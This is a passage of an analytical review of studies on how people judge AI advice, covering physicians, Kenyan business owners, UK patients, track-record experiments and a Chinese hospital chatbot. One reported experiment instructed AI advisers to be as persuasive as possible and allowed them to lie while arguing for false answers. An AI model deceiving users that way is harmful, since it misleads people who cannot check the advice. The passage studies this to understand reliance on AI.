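An experiment with natural errors gave more encouraging results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They changed their answers 64% of the time when the AI could have corrected them and 35% of the time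 when it was misleading them, so they could tell good advice from bad to a useful extent.

The physicians gave up a right answer much more often when the AI's wrong answer looked well supported. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one cited source backed the wrong answer, and in two of the 25 where they saw no such support. These physicians had looked at the evidence, so it would be unfair to say they had stopped checking. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign how convincing the sources were, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder in other ways.

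### The EU's rule on oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

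Teaching people about automation bias seems to reduce commission errors (following wrong instructions) but not omission errors (missing events that the aid doesn't report). In Skitka's experiment with pairs, some students learned about both errors and how to prevent them. They followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with the usual training. Telling students that they had to verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" next to each one. None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent and there was no instruction to question.

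## Choosing which suggestions to act on: business owners and patients

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI gave one answer, which a person could accept or reject. But many questions at work have no single answer. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot how to get more customers will usually receive a list of ideas, which may include good, useless and harmful ones. Nobody has the time or money to carry out every idea, so the shopkeeper can't always follow the AI and has to choose.

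Suppose a chatbot gives two shopkeepers the same four ideas. One idea would raise profit by 12%, two would change nothing and one would lower profit by 10%. The first shopkeeper picks the good idea 60% of the time and the bad one 10% of the time, and gains 6.2% on average. The second picks the bad idea 60% of the time and the good one 10% of the time, and loses 4.8% on average. A researcher who looked only at their average result would find a gain of 0.7% and might conclude that the chatbot has almost no effect.

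### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues found a similar pattern in a field experiment in Kenya, which they describe in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. In 2023 they recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements. The owners ran farms, clothes shops, food stalls, cybercafes and many other businesses. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

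The researchers randomly chose 322 owners to receive a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. The guides served as a placebo because earlier research had found that people rarely use such material. Only one of the 640 owners later mentioned them. Owners reported their revenue and profits in up to seven surveys, three before the adviser became available and four afterwards, and 97% completed all seven.

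The adviser was instructed to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions and to avoid costly ones. Owners could type a number to learn more about a suggestion. They received a warning that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful and that they should think carefully about what to implement. The average user received about two dozen suggestions over the experiment.

Access to the adviser had no detectable effect on average. The results looked very different when the researchers made a pre-planned split of the owners into a weaker and a stronger half, based on revenue and profits before the experiment. The appendix also gives p-values corrected for the number of tests, because running several tests makes a false positive more likely.

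| | Effect of access to the adviser | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | None detectable | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weaker half | Nearly 10% worse | Below 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Stronger half | Over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Difference between the halves | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.01 | 0.02 |

There is fairly good evidence that weaker businesses were harmed and that the effect differed between the weaker and stronger halves. The gain for stronger businesses is larger but less certain, because profits vary so much among successful firms, and it is not significant at the usual 5% level. The published abstract of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* therefore states only that high performers "may have benefited".

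These results also depend somewhat on the scale used to measure success. Otis and colleagues' plan included versions of the analysis on a scale similar to a logarithm, which compares proportional changes, and in a 2024 draft they acknowledge that these versions gave their weakest results. They prefer to measure in shillings because the other scale gives enormous influence to owners who report zero revenue or profit. That is a good reason, but the estimates are still less secure than the corrected p-values alone suggest.

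People in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed did better with AI on average, but the weaker Kenyan business owners did worse. The new customer-service agents whom Autor cites gained from AI, but they needed help with only one narrow task, whereas the Kenyan owners could ask about anything and had to decide which of many suggestions to carry out.

Accounts differ on how familiar the owners were with chatbots. According to the appendix, 36% of them (38% in the control group) used ChatGPT at least once a week before the experiment. But *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article the researchers wrote for managers in 2026, reports that 80% had never used ChatGPT or any other generative AI tool. Both figures can't be right, and the appendix is more credible because its figure comes from a table of survey data and agrees with the "one-third" in an early draft.

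If more than a third of the control group already used ChatGPT every week, the experiment compared a free adviser designed for Kenyan businesses with whatever the owners were already using, not with an absence of AI advice. Inexperience with chatbots probably doesn't explain the harm. The adviser's effect did not differ detectably between weekly ChatGPT users and everyone else (p = 0.52), although the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

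### Harder questions or worse choices

The researchers have given two different explanations of why the weaker owners lost. In their February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to the questions owners asked. Weaker owners tended to ask about harder problems, which good advice might not solve. To compare the questions, the researchers used a language model to place each one on a scale between two examples, a shop facing bankruptcy because of low demand and an owner with 20,000 shillings to spend on expanding into a new location.

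The evidence for this was weak. The difference between the halves was 0.22 standard deviations (p = 0.10), and it was significant only when the researchers analyzed each message separately instead of each owner (p = 0.04).

Later versions say that the two halves asked similar questions and received similar advice, and that the difference lay in which advice they selected and how they implemented it. Among owners who used the adviser, the weaker half averaged 18.7 messages each and the stronger half 15.5. The median owner in each half received 15 suggestions, and answers averaged 168 words for the weaker half and 166 for the stronger. The topics were also similar. In the later 2024 draft, the researchers trained a program to guess from an owner's questions which half the owner belonged to. It was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger half.

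The researchers then looked at how owners described recent changes to their businesses. Owners in the weaker half were more likely to mention discounts or advertising if they had the adviser. Owners in the stronger half were not, but those with the adviser used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests they made more specific changes. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories. A car-wash owner introduced a detergent that customers wanted and sold cold sodas to those who were waiting.

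The researchers illustrated their explanation with a hypothetical chart in which cutting prices lowers a business's performance and renting out gaming accessories raises it. The experiment did not measure the effect of any single suggestion. Doing so would have required randomly assigning suggestions to owners.

Two conversations in the appendix show what choosing among suggestions involved. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after the supplier did, and was losing customers. The adviser's ideas included bulk discounts and small free gifts, which are hard to afford when costs have just gone up. The seller then asked what else to stock, and the adviser suggested tea and coffee, cereal, bread, sweeteners, and other dairy products. The seller chose the dairy products but couldn't find a reliable supplier, and customers didn't like them. The seller later told the adviser that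 yogurt had failed and asked for new ideas, and the adviser first suggested making cheese.

The other conversation was with an owner in the stronger half, who ran a fast-food joint beside a minibus terminus. The adviser suggested more distinctive dishes, and the owner objected that they would cost more to make and customers had little money. When the adviser recommended asking customers for feedback, the owner pointed out that many were passengers in transit, whose opinions might not apply to everyday trade. The owner eventually tried a special meal and reported fair returns.

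The fast-food owner checked the advice against knowledge of the customers that the adviser didn't have. This is domain knowledge, but no business course would have taught it. The milk seller presumably knew a lot about selling milk, but chose poorly by entering a market where that knowledge was less useful. The researchers picked these two conversations as examples, so we can't tell from them how often owners in either half reasoned this way.

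### Judgment or circumstances

In their article for managers, the researchers attribute the split to whether owners had the judgment to tell good AI advice from bad. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access." If they are right, the experiment is strong evidence for the verification objection, because it shows people losing money by acting on advice they could not evaluate. But they did not measure the owners' judgment or expertise in the experiment.

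The study divided owners into stronger and weaker halves by past revenue and profits, which depend on location, savings, competition and luck as well as skill. Because the researchers measured both in shillings, the stronger half consisted largely of bigger businesses. A skilled tailor in a poor village could easily rank below a careless shopkeeper on a busy street. The median owner had been in business for only one year, so many had had little time for their skill to show in their results.

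The figures on discounts and advertising fit the researchers' explanation less neatly than they first appear to. These are the approximate shares of owners who mentioned either one when describing changes to their business:

| | Without the adviser | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger half | 55% | 50% |

Without the adviser, the stronger owners mentioned discounts or advertising more often than the weaker ones. The adviser raised the weaker owners' rate to about the same level. The stronger owners mentioned them slightly less often with the adviser, but that difference could be due to chance. If discounts and advertising were simply bad ideas that people with good judgment avoid, the stronger owners should have mentioned them less often than the weaker ones.

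Two owners with equally good judgment could follow the same suggestion and get very different results, because an idea may suit one business and not another. For example, two shops might both sell shirts for 1,000 shillings, but one pays 600 shillings per shirt and the other pays 800. If both cut their prices by 10%, the first shop's profit per shirt falls from 400 shillings to 300, so it has to sell a third more shirts to earn as much as before. The second shop's profit per shirt falls from 200 shillings to 100, so it has to sell twice as many.

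An owner who understood this would reject the suggestion to discount, so judgment may still be part of the explanation. Anyone who knows what a shirt costs can do the sum in a minute, if they think to do it. But weaker owners may also have had no better option. Renting out gaming accessories requires money to buy them and a cybercafe full of customers who play games, whereas anyone can announce a discount. The February 2024 draft mentions that the problems weaker owners asked about often take capital to solve, and that many of the adviser's recommendations were costly to implement. Both points are as plausible as they were before the researchers changed their main explanation.

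Similar topics do not rule out the first explanation either, because "customer acquisition" covers both a thriving shop that wants more customers and a failing one that has lost most of them. The estimated difference in difficulty was also imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to nearly half a standard deviation.

Some of the evidence about choices may have cause and effect reversed. Among owners with the AI adviser, about 11% of the stronger ones mentioned it when describing the changes they had made, compared with 2% or 3% of the weaker ones. The researchers take this as a sign that stronger owners worked with the AI to find suitable ideas. But owners described these changes in the same surveys in which they reported their profits, and those whose profits had risen may have been more inclined to credit the adviser.

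Another experiment could test whether weaker owners mostly lacked money or judgment by giving some of them a cash grant along with the AI, and others a coach or a group of fellow owners to help them choose among its suggestions. The grant should help more than the coach or group if the main problem was money, and less if it was judgment.

The experiment shows that open-ended advice can leave people worse off than no advice, and that the people it harms may be those who need help the most. It provides much weaker evidence about why this happens. It also provides little evidence about how much training would have prevented the losses, since more than half of the owners had completed college and all ran a business.

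### Chatbots and medical decisions

Patients who consult a chatbot about their symptoms also have to choose among suggestions. Their choices are easier to judge, because doctors can agree on the right answers beforehand. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026).

Participants imagined having the symptoms in one of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache during a night out. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one of those conditions. Most participants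 did this for two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

Three of the groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models to see how well the models did without a user.

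| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | About 43% |
| People without a chatbot | A little under half | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group named one in a little under half of responses, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

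The first row probably overstates what a careful patient could achieve. Doctors wrote the text that the models received, and although it contained some irrelevant details, it described every important symptom clearly. A real patient has to work out how to describe a pain. The models' advice on the level of care was also wrong in almost half the cases, so even a user who always followed it would have made many mistakes.

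### Where the information was lost

By searching the conversations, Bean and colleagues could see how often the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition to the user.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The chatbot mentioned one to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final answer named one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

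The first drop, of about 26 percentage points on average, happened before users had anything to choose from. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the chatbot needed, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. One person with gallstone symptoms did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

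Two users with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It told the other user to lie down in a dark room. The researchers cite this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, and a good adviser should have asked the second user how the headache began. But a doctor would have known to mention the sudden onset without being asked.

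People need knowledge to judge advice, and unless the AI asks the right questions, they also need some domain knowledge to describe a case well enough to get good advice. Someone who has left out an important symptom can't easily detect the problem by reading the answer, because the answer may be sensible for the case they described.

The second drop was larger, at more than 34 points on average. In around half or more of the conversations where the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, the user's final answer did not include one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. So users did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

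Users would have scored about twice as well by copying every condition the chatbot mentioned, because the scoring did not penalize wrong ones. But they would still have had to decide what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance when the list included both a tension headache and a bleed around the brain.

Some participants found sensible ways to test the advice without medical training. One appeared to withhold information on purpose and later used it to check the chatbot's suggestions. Another, whose scenario described the pain of a kidney stone, redirected Llama 3 after it misinterpreted the symptoms. Others relied on how the chatbot came across, including one who explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

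Participants were not ill and received only £2.25, so they may have been less careful than real patients. This can't fully explain why those with chatbots did worse at naming conditions than the control group, which received the same pay. Perhaps a page on the NHS website makes it easier to see whether a condition fits, because it lists the condition's symptoms together. Fear could make real patients more careful, but it could also make them think less clearly.

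The trial had no group of nurses or doctors, so it can't show how much better people with medical knowledge would have chosen. It does show that laypeople can have a correct suggestion on the screen and still not use it. Testing only the chatbots' medical knowledge would not have revealed this. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

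### Newer models

Both experiments used models that are now old. The Kenyan adviser ran on the 2023 version of GPT-4, and the Oxford conversations took place between August and October 2024. Current models make fewer mistakes, so their lists should contain fewer bad suggestions. A model that prompted users for missing symptoms could also recover much of what the Oxford participants left out.

It is harder to predict whether people would choose better. Among the three models in the Oxford trial, greater medical knowledge did not lead to better conversations. When the models were tested alone, Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often and Command R+ least often, but Command R+ mentioned one most often in conversations with users. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

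Tests without human users are not a good substitute for tests with them. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, much better than the people had done. The simulated results also did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult when naming conditions, and only weakly predicted which they would find difficult when choosing care.

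Most research on newer medical chatbots has this limitation. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in February 2026, tested a more recent product on 60 written cases. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the product underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), however, argues that such failures depend partly on how researchers set up the test. Neither side tested whether patients act well on the advice. In August 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* still relied on the Oxford trial for evidence about the public. Neither that trial nor the Kenyan experiment appears to have a published replication with newer models and human users.

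Better models may help less when the user has information that the AI can't look up. A current model would probably not suggest cheese to someone whose dairy products had just failed. But its advice would not reflect that a restaurant's customers were mostly passengers in transit unless the owner mentioned this, either unprompted or in answer to a question from the model.

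## Learning from results whether an AI adviser can be trusted

A person who can't judge a piece of advice may still be able to judge the adviser. Most car owners can't check a mechanic's diagnosis, but they notice whether the car starts once it's fixed, and after several repairs they have some idea how good the mechanic is. If workers can learn about an AI in the same way, its track record could partly make up for their lack of domain knowledge.

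### Five signs of a good expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records. He was writing about human experts, and some of this evidence is much less useful for judging AI.

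A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests that a debate can still help, because an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can give them too. Such replies are close to worthless as a sign of knowledge in language models, which are fluent even when they are wrong. A user with a single AI adviser also doesn't hear from an opposing expert.

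Agreement between experts is stronger evidence when they reach their views independently. Suppose two advisers each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent and they agree, the probability that they are right rises to 94%. If the second simply repeats the first, it stays at 80%. Goldman shows that even an expert who only partly follows another adds nothing if they are as likely to echo the other's mistakes as the other's right answers. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but disputes that Goldman's principle holds in general. The principle does hold for exact copies, so ten colleagues who got the same answer from the same chatbot are not ten independent sources. Different models may also share mistakes, which limits the value of asking a second AI.

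An AI's credentials are mostly test scores, whereas a medical student who passes an exam has usually also treated patients under supervision. The models in the Oxford trial did well on exam questions but often failed to help real users.

Bias is often easier for a novice to detect than ignorance. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot's user can easily find out which company made it, but not how that company's interests affect a particular answer. If all developers have similar interests, comparing their products won't reveal the bias either.

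Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's current answers may still be able to judge old ones, because some claims become easier to check with time. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if the novice doesn't know what it is.

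Judging advisers by their results works fairly well for AI too, and in one respect it works better than for human advisers, because many people can pool their experience of the same model. But an AI's abilities are uneven, so its success on one task is weaker evidence about a similar task than a person's success would be. A mechanic who is good with brakes, for example, is probably competent with clutches.

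### Five conversations with an AI adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an AI's track record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to choose whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

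The adviser's track record came from the first four conversations, in which it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's own answer. The researchers then measured the switch rate. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

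| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant had answered correctly and confidently (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| One the participant had answered correctly and confidently (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

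Without feedback, participants trusted an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as much as one that had been right four times (38% versus 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). With feedback, the adviser's record made a large difference, but 61% of unsure participants still followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times.

In Experiment 3 the adviser's fifth answer was always wrong, so everyone who switched gave up a correct answer. Seeing the adviser's good record therefore did harm. Of the participants who received feedback on its earlier answers, 67% switched, compared with 38% of those who had an equally good adviser but no feedback. Trusting the adviser after four right answers was reasonable, but participants could not tell from its record whether the next answer was right. Feedback changed how readily they accepted advice, but it did not teach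 them to tell good advice from bad. In Experiment 1, where the adviser's last answer was right for about half of the participants, they switched 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong.

People can also learn which answers to trust if something about the advice signals its quality. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only how confident an AI was in each answer, guessed whether the answer was correct, and immediately found out. They got better with practice, even when the researchers had reversed the signal so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. If an AI sounds equally sure of everything, its users can't learn to tell good answers from bad ones by how confident it sounds.

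### True claims, false claims and human advisers

Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the AI persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. These figures include only conversations in which the AI's record could not distort the comparison. If true claims were much easier to defend than false ones, people might not need feedback.

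The advantage was larger for participants who had been more confident. The researchers estimate that it was about one percentage point for those who were 50% sure of their answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% sure, mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to talk out of their answer. However, confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. There was no advantage when the AI stated an answer without discussing it. Discussion may give people with some relevant knowledge a chance to notice that an argument doesn't fit what they know.

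Even when participants resisted false claims, they did not become warier of the adviser. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, those without feedback switched answers 81% of the time when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet by the fifth question, those with the bad adviser trusted it as much as the others trusted the good one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

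Participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a subject answered more questions on it correctly, but were no better at resisting the AI. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted it slightly more. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the experiments can't show how experts would do.

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants received feedback. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the humans in 65%. On the last question, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of participants, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

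The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and the researchers told them which answer to defend, whether or not they believed it. They may have gained little from a good record because they explained even right answers badly. When defending the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. They were also much less convincing when they defended falsehoods (33%) than truths (65%), while the AI's gap was smaller (63% and 78%) and not quite statistically significant. Someone who is used to noticing when other people are defending a weak position may therefore find it harder to notice this with an AI.

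Participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates at one American university, and nobody earned more for answering correctly. The questions were deliberately hard, and participants answered only about half correctly before any advice. The researchers had also instructed the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie. An ordinary chatbot that makes an honest mistake might argue for it less skillfully, or might be more convincing because nothing in its instructions conflicts with its answer. Ordinary chatbots are also not wrong every time, so users usually have to notice smaller differences in accuracy, which should take more than four results.

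These limits affect the exact percentages more than the difference between feedback and no feedback. That difference appeared between the first two experiments and again within the third, which assigned feedback at random. The feedback was also much better than most workers get, because it was immediate, correct and about one piece of advice at a time.

### When the buyer can't judge even afterwards

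Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give the examples of clothes, which people can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge only by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't readily judge even after using them.

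Repairs are a standard example of a service that customers can't fully judge even afterward, yet Goldman uses them to show that novices can check an expert's record. Both points are right because, as Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, the customer can typically tell whether a service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. If a mechanic replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment, the customer can tell that the car runs, but not that the adjustment would have been enough.

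*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes undertreatment, where customers get too little, from overtreatment, where they get more than they need. It also describes overcharging, where customers pay for work that nobody did. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This fits the idea that knowledgeable patients avoid unnecessary surgery, although doctors' families may also differ from other people in their health.

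Most of this research is about experts who know the right answer and profit from hiding it. An AI that recommends a repair usually isn't selling one, but the user faces the same difficulty if the AI is mistaken. Suppose it recommends a new pump whenever a washing machine won't drain, but half of these machines only have a blocked filter, which the repairer clears while fitting the pump. Every machine will work afterwards, so a repairer who doesn't know to check the filter first will think the AI was right every time.

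### How fast and how clearly results come back

Some kinds of work give better feedback than others.

| Advice about | When a result arrives | What it shows | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a machine | Minutes to days | Whether the fault is gone | Whether a cheaper repair would have worked |
| Diagnosing a minor illness | Days to weeks | Whether the patient got better | Whether the patient would have recovered anyway |
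| Filing a tax return | Months or years, if ever | Whether the tax office objected | Errors it didn't look for, and missed deductions |
| Choosing a business strategy | Months or years | Whether profits rose | Whether the strategy was the reason |

A technician who repairs the same kind of machine every day can learn quite quickly which of an AI's suggestions fail. A nurse's experience is harder to interpret. Suppose 95% of patients with a minor illness recover within a week on the right treatment, and 80% recover on a useless one. If the nurse initially thinks the AI's treatment is equally likely to be right or useless, a recovery should raise the probability that it was right from 50% to only 54%. A patient who doesn't recover provides stronger evidence, but may go to a different clinic, and then the nurse never finds out.

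Feedback on tax advice is also one-sided. A clerk is more likely to hear from the tax office about claiming too much than about claiming too little. An AI that always errs toward paying more tax could therefore seem flawless for years, and the clerk might learn to prefer it to a more accurate one.

Business results come slowly and have many causes. If a shop's monthly profits typically vary by 30% around their average for unrelated reasons, the owner would need about six years of records before a change and six years after it to detect a 10% improvement with reasonable confidence. That is why the Kenyan experiment needed hundreds of firms and a control group to detect effects of roughly that size.

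Rare errors take time to show up, even when results are fast and clear. An AI that errs in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right, so a worker would need to see about 300 correct answers in a row to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1%. At three cases a week, that takes about two years, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. Jones and colleagues had to change models between experiments because OpenAI was phasing out GPT-4.5. Waiting for rare errors to appear is also a risky way to learn if those errors are the dangerous ones.

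### Patients who asked a chatbot first

Advice can change decisions even where nobody gets clear feedback on it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran a field experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. After patients booked online with certain physicians, the researchers offered a random half of them a medical chatbot to consult before the visit. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits. Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had access.

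The chatbot included a caution in 88% of the replies that mentioned antibiotics and 91% of those that mentioned traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without any caution in 94.5% of the replies that mentioned them. Patients rarely raised these subjects themselves. They mentioned ordinary medication in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot brought it up in 59% of its replies.

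Physicians' decisions shifted in the same direction. Among patients with access to the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. If access affected only the patients who used the chatbot, using it lowered the chance of a prescription by about 27 points and raised the chance of a test by about 16. The changes occurred mainly among physicians who described themselves as open to patients' input. Total spending stayed about the same.

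Chen and colleagues attribute the tilt largely to developers' fear of liability. A developer could be sued over a drug its chatbot recommended, whereas patients and insurers pay for an unnecessary test. Chen and colleagues also note that OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal harm as an objective. Their explanation is plausible, but a careful doctor advising a stranger online would probably also warn against taking antibiotics unsupervised and suggest a test, so the tilt alone doesn't prove that developers were motivated by liability.

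Patients could hardly discover the tilt from their own results, whatever its cause. Someone whose test comes back normal is relieved but can't tell whether the test was necessary, and someone who recovers without a drug doesn't know whether they would have recovered sooner with it. The chatbot may also have weakened patients' trust in their physicians, whose advice they couldn't check either. Patients with access to the chatbot reported less satisfaction with the visit and less intention to follow the physician's advice. But only 13% of patients answered the survey, and several of these estimates are imprecise.

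The researchers don't say whether the chatbot left patients better or worse off. Overprescribing is common in China, so fewer prescriptions may have been an improvement. Patients with access to the chatbot were also slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but that could be due to chance, or to patients going elsewhere or deciding not to seek more care. To settle the question, someone with a doctor's knowledge would have to work out which of the avoided prescriptions and additional tests were medically justified.

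## Aids and safeguards for people who cannot check advice themselves

People who can't judge AI advice, even from its results, may still benefit from a chatbot that explains its answer, links to a source, states its confidence or declines to answer. These aids can improve discrimination, meaning people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, or they can merely make people more trusting or more skeptical overall. A colleague or specialist can also check the advice, but that takes their time.

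### Explanations and source text

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 US adults to check details that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had planted plausible errors in about 30% of the answers. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw only an AI's explanation of the answer.

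| What participants saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% |

The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average accuracy and overall acceptance rate. They suggest that the explanations mainly made people more accepting. On the standard measure of discrimination, which is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, the three groups score about 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. Their overall accuracy was also similar (86%, 83% and 81%), and the differences could be due to chance. But the groups made different kinds of mistakes. Of every 100 answers, people who saw explanations accepted about 18 wrong ones, compared with 6 for people who saw paragraphs. That difference matters a lot if accepting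 a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

All three groups did better than the 70% they would have scored by accepting every answer, and they told right answers from wrong ones far better than the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, who scored about 0.4. The groups could do this by reading carefully, without knowing anything about the animals. Source text can therefore replace domain knowledge when people are checking whether an answer matches a document. It helps much less when they have to judge whether the document is right or applies to a particular patient.

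The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told that AI, a small open model, to justify the answer. It sometimes pointed out the error anyway. An AI that really checked the answers would presumably have misled fewer people.

Short extracts also have limits, since they can leave out parts of an article that a summary needs to draw on. For simple answers, such as a location, the type of aid made no detectable difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with explanations. They also seemed more accurate than people with a three-paragraph extract, though that difference could be due to chance.

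Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review other experiments and find a similar pattern. Explanations can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong ones. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. But a source only helps readers who can interpret it. Even Chanda and colleagues' dermatology physicians often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

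### Warnings and stated confidence

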